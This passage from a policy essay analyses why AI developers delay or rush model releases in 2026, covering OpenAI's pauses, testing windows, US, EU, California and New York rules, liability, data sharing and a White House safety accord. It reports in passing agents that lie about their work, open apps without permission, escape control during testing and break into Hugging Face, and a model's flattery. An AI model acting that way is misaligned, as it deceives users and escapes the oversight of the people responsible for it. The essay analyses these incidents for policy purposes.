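Accidents helped bring about these delays. The July break-in made an abstract risk concrete by harming another company, and the government-website incidents led to a pause within hours. After an accident, staff who want a delay no longer have to prove that a problem is possible, and executives can explain the lost time to investors. But if companies slow down only after an accident, the delay will come too late to prevent the first failure of each kind.

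Written rules seem to have mattered too. Fortune reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI could have avoided a pause by rating Astra lower, and the evidence was still preliminary when the company gave its first warning. Neither its August post on pacing nor its September post on Astra cited the clause on competitors as a reason to relax the rules, although Anthropic had publicly declined to slow down.

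Developers can also have commercial reasons to be cautious. OpenAI sells agents that work in customers' files, email and software. If an agent lies about its work or opens an app without permission, the customer is harmed first and may cancel the contract. In terms of the stopping formula, the developer bears a large part of the loss from such a flaw, so it has good reason to test for it. Those reasons are weaker for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, such as help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back a model that was pleasant to use but dangerous to other people.

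A company planning to sell shares to the public has further reasons to be careful, since a serious accident shortly before the sale could lower the share price and lead to lawsuits. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for such a sale. But investors also want growth, and OpenAI's were already complaining about its revenue, so the planned sale could have made the company either more or less careful.

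Delaying GPT-6.1 was easier for OpenAI because it had other new models on sale. When it held GPT-6.1 back, GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and the company had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Customers who wanted something new from OpenAI already had it. A developer whose best model was a year old would have found the same decision much harder.

The record fits poorly with the idea that only a clear leader can be cautious. When OpenAI paused in August, it was earning much less than Anthropic, which said it had no need to slow down. OpenAI may have been ahead in capability, since Astra set a record when it came out. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that the leader in capability will take more care. OpenAI's pause is consistent with that, but one would also expect a pause from the company that had just had the accident.

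Calls for a joint slowdown accompanied the delays but produced no agreement. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui, but two weeks later the company paused alone. President Trump said that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wanted common standards partly so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage, which suggests that companies that had just accepted such a disadvantage did not want to do so repeatedly.

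### What the announcements leave out

These delays show that developers sometimes wait even while a rival is active, but we can't infer from them how often developers wait when they should. Five announced delays could come from five risky models or from fifty, because a company has good reason to announce a delay and good reason to keep quiet if it ignores its testers' doubts.

Some of the missing cases have become public in other ways. Employees told the press about reviewers' doubts about Bard, and the public learned of testers' doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o after the model's flattery had been widely criticized. If a company overrules its testers and no obvious problem follows, outsiders will probably never find out.

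The announced delays may also have had other causes. 刘 quotes online commenters who suspected that safety could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. A model that ignores instructions is both unsafe and disappointing as a product, so outsiders can hardly tell which problem caused a delay. Commenters also asked what evidence would let anyone outside OpenAI confirm that the new safeguards worked.

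A delay does not always mean more testing. OpenAI spent much of August isolating its research computers and building monitors. It paused many tests until their environments met the new standard, though it moved safety work to compliant environments first. In September it paused evaluation of its most capable models as well as training, according to 凤凰网. That pause was sensible after an evaluation had led to a real attack, but the company learned less about those models for a time.

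Although OpenAI slowed Astra's release partly to add safety tests, Apollo still had only three days with the model.

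## Laws and agreements that change the payoff

Common standards like those OpenAI called for can put cautious developers at less of a disadvantage. Governments could also require the same testing of every developer, make companies pay more for the harm a flawed model does, or reduce what a company gains by being first. As of December 2026, most American measures are voluntary, and hardly any rules include a suggested length for testing.

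### The same wait for everyone

Suppose two developers finish similar models a week apart, and both must test for 30 days before release. They still release a week apart and in the same order. In the stopping example, the developer that lost $40 million a week from delay tested for 0.9 weeks and released with an 8% chance of a flaw. If it tested for all of the required 30 days, that chance would fall to 3.4%. Society's expected loss from the flaw would fall from $800 million to about $340 million, and the extra delay would cost society about $34 million.

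The developer would probably stop testing on the 30th day, because waiting longer would again lose business to rivals. It might also do little testing in that time, since officials can check a date more easily than the quality of the work. Many small updates would not need 30 days of testing, while some agents that work for days on one task would need more. A minimum wait would therefore also need rules on what to test.

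### Federal testing in the United States

No federal law requires developers to let anyone test a model before release, so the government relies on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The companies that joined in May agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards, which lets officials see what the underlying model can do. An interagency group under the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The government has not disclosed the terms of the agreements or the group's benchmarks.

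An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence, but warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of one that President Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it.

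Other government actions have made cooperation look less optional. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Claude Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, a restriction Altman announced as "bad news". The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after the export controls no developer could treat such a request as voluntary.

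That reading of the government's power is reasonable, but it doesn't give developers the assurance that a common rule would. The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework in August and did not publish it. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor release its own. A developer that fears such treatment still has to guess when its rivals will release. Because the order concerns hacking, a model could also pass the review without anyone testing whether it lies to its users.

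Congress is considering stronger proposals. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place.

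| Proposal | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

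The SAFE draft also covers models before internal use, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. Hashim thinks its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three was law in early December.

### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act sets binding testing rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. According to the Act's preamble, they should do this especially before a model first goes on the market. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide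 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not set a testing time, but companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks before release and to release it only if they judge those risks acceptable, by criteria they have largely set themselves. They also promise to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Signatories should allow enough time to do the evaluations properly, and the code's suggested minimum for most of them is 20 business days. METR had half that time to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

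California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and explains how far outside evaluators took part. The law therefore forbids the kind of late reporting that Google and xAI practised in 2025, for the models it covers. It doesn't require a particular test or any waiting period.

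The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's reported revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every 20 minutes. If each week of delay costs a company $10 million, the maximum fine equals the cost of about 17 hours of delay. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal rules could still override both state laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft published around the time of the June order would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

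| Rule | Requires testing before release? | Sets a minimum time? | Requires publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements and June order | No, companies take part voluntarily | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No | Mostly reports to regulators |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign | No, but it suggests 20 business days for most evaluations | Mostly reports to regulators |
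| California's SB 53 | Only what the company's own framework promises | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only what the company's own framework promises | No | Yes |

The European rules come closest to making every developer take the same care, because they apply to any company that offers a covered model in Europe, wherever it is based. But a company can release a model elsewhere first and in Europe later, so it and its American rivals still compete to release first outside Europe.

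### Raising the cost of a flawed release

Making companies liable for harm to others raises the loss *L* in the stopping formula without requiring a regulator to know how long testing should take. The company, which knows more about its model, can decide how long to test.

California is trying to use existing law this way. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over incidents including the attack on Hugging Face. The state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and alleges the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It wants damages and a court order to stop the risky activity, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California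 Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified.

The suit directly tests the claim that commercial haste made a developer careless, but it concerns accidents during testing, before the models' release. A victory for the state would give developers more reason to isolate their test environments, but would do less to stop them from ending tests early. A company might respond by running fewer dangerous tests or writing less down. Bonta accuses OpenAI of disregarding red flags, and a company that tests more thoroughly will find more red flags for a lawyer to quote. Courts could reduce this problem by treating careful testing as a defence.

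Florida's June lawsuit is closer to a dispute about a release date. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. If courts accepted that theory, executives would take a bigger risk by overruling their testers. So far, both states have only made allegations.

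### Companies that could not pay for a catastrophe

Liability deters a company less when a disaster would bankrupt it, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If OpenAI caused a disaster of that size, it could pay for at most 9% of the damage, and probably far less, because its valuation depends on future profits that such a disaster would destroy.

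Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that would cause $16 trillion of harm. As in the earlier example, testers have about a 22% chance of finding the flaw in any week, and each week of delay costs $10 million. Under the stopping formula, 24 weeks of testing would be best for society. A company with $1.4 trillion to lose would test for about 14 weeks, and a company worth $10 billion would release at once. Liability therefore deters small companies least, and they may also have the least to spend on testing.

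A government could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers with enough money to pay claims a reason to check the developers' work. But insurers will not cover unlimited losses. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, but the law caps what they owe.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages after near misses, when the company can still pay them. Suppose one in 100 break-ins by runaway agents would cause $1 billion of damage that no victim could recover. A court could then add $10 million to the damages for each break-in, even if the harm was slight. This would suit cases like Hugging Face, though a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. The SAFE draft would make such cases easier to bring because it would hold developers liable for unintended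 actions their models take against outsiders.

### A smaller prize for being first

If early release brings a lasting advantage through usage data, a government could require the leader to share that data. The best precedent is the US case against Google over search. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, a federal judge ordered it in September 2025 to share some of its search index and some records of how people use its search engine, but not advertising data, with qualified competitors. He also barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini app, and in December he limited default placement deals to one year. Google appealed in January 2026.

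In Hagiu and Wright's model of learning from customers, a leader that shared all its user data with a rival would gain no lasting data advantage from releasing early. In the earlier example with steady learning, a rival without data needed a product 3.2 points better to displace a leader with six months of data. The rival would need no such advantage if it received those six months of records and everything the leader collected later, and learned from them as well as the leader did.

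Sharing usage data can also weaken a developer's reason to improve its product. Suppose an improvement based on that data would cost the developer $6 million. It would bring in $4 million more from existing customers and $5 million from customers who leave rivals, for a profit of $3 million. If the rivals could use the same data to make the same improvement, the $5 million would disappear and the developer would lose $2 million, so it would not make the improvement. Companies would also have less reason to sell below cost to win customers whose data everyone would receive.

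One compromise is to share records only after, say, six months. That would preserve some of the reward for collecting them, but also some of the reward for being first. A regulator can't use record sharing to fully remove the incentive to hurry without weakening the incentive to improve.

Chatbot records are harder to share than search records because they can contain medical problems, private code and business plans, and removing a name often isn't enough to hide who wrote them. The court order requiring Google to share search data came almost five years after the government sued, and followed proof of illegal conduct. A court would need similar proof to impose such an order on an AI developer, unless lawmakers wrote a new rule.

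Sharing user data might make a race more dangerous by helping weaker developers catch up. Models of rivalry mostly predict that companies take less care when there are more of them or when the leader has a smaller lead. Sharing data about accidents and failed safeguards would avoid much of this danger, because it would help every developer test better without giving away its customers' work.

Easier switching also has an uncertain effect. Governments could require companies to let users take their chat histories and settings to another assistant, or require common technical formats so that businesses can change models without rewriting their software. Customers won early would then be less likely to stay, but a late developer would lose customers faster. If a week's delay drives away 1% of customers for 24 months, the developer loses 0.24 months' revenue. If easier switching means that 5%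 leave but return after three months, it loses 0.15 months' revenue. If 10% leave for three months, it loses 0.30 months' revenue, more than when switching was harder.

### Calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

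Amodei made his own appeal to slow AI development on 12 September, days after a researcher had left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). His essay proposed three steps, but Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only one was a commitment. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators to its offices with access similar to an employee's. The other two steps were requests to the rest of the industry. Anthropic acted on its commitment, and a METR team started work inside the company in October, but admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development.

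Seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's current term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which SpaceX owns. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that calls for four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

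The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". It originally had no deadlines either. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

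An auditor who starts in January could still improve testing by noticing when a company skips tests or ignores the results, but the published commitments don't let the auditor delay a release. Public promises may still have some legal force, because a company that falsely claims to keep them could be sued for deception. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already alleges deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

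OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits is closer to real restraint. It suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit and its developer must show adequate safeguards before going on. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the word fragment that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* fragments

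perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a better, lower perplexity of 2. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and the best possible score is harder to reach than on many benchmarks. But to compare models, companies would have to use the same text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking or acting as an agent without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI wants the first safety check to concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the check.

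### Checking that rivals keep their word

A joint limit needs verification, because each company gains by secretly continuing its work while the others wait. Evaluators embedded in the companies could notice a violation sooner than rivals, who see only the launch.

Deciding what evaluators may tell others is harder, as Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's October assessment showed. An evaluator could confirm only that a company was within the agreed limit and had finished the agreed tests. Rivals would then depend on the evaluator's judgement and independence, so it would help if the company under review could not choose or dismiss the evaluator. Under the SAFE draft, government staff would do this work.

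Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement. An engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

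Under antitrust law, companies can more safely agree on how to test for biological risk than on when to release, because common tests leave them free to compete on everything else. They can also ask the government to impose a limit, since obeying a law isn't collusion. An informal request from officials gives them much less protection. If Congress wants developers to agree on a pace among themselves, it would be wise to exempt them explicitly from antitrust law and have officials present to stop them from discussing prices or customers.

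### Developers outside the agreement

Axios reports that American companies and officials fear a slowdown would let China take the lead, as developers of open-weight models there are catching up. If a group of companies agreed to test longer before release, how much of their lead they lost would depend on whether they kept developing the next model during the tests. For example, they might be four months ahead of everyone else and add one month of testing to each release. If research continued during the tests, each model would come out a month later, and their lead in public products would shrink once, from four months to three. If they stopped developing the next model while they tested, they would lose another month with each generation, and the lead would be gone after four generations.

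The fear is therefore a stronger argument against long pauses in development than against a few more weeks of testing. Governments can also apply testing rules to every model sold in their market, including foreign ones, as the EU does. This would protect members from losing home customers to an untested rival, but it would not stop anyone from downloading weights published abroad.

### The charge that rules protect the leaders

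Testing rules can help large companies because much of the cost is the same for a business of any size. A $20 million testing programme would take less than 0.1% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million a year. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* raises this objection to government tests, warning that they could help companies thwart open-source competitors and would slow American developers. It argues that standard tests should come from the market instead. But the market has had years to produce them, and evaluators still depend on developers for access.

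Support from the leading companies makes the charge more plausible. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both back a comprehensive federal bill, and a leading company has an obvious interest in rules that keep others from catching up. But it could also want such rules for the reason the petition gave, that being careful alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. Either motive would lead to the same public statements, so the details of a rule are better evidence than who supports it.

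A rule that requires newcomers to get a licence through a secret process, or lets the current leaders write the standards, protects those leaders from competition, whatever its purpose. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company with a dangerous model then has fewer duties. It also has less to fear from a lawsuit, because it could pay for so little of the damage from a disaster. A government could address this by basing the duty to test on what a model can do and paying for the tests of companies that can't afford them.
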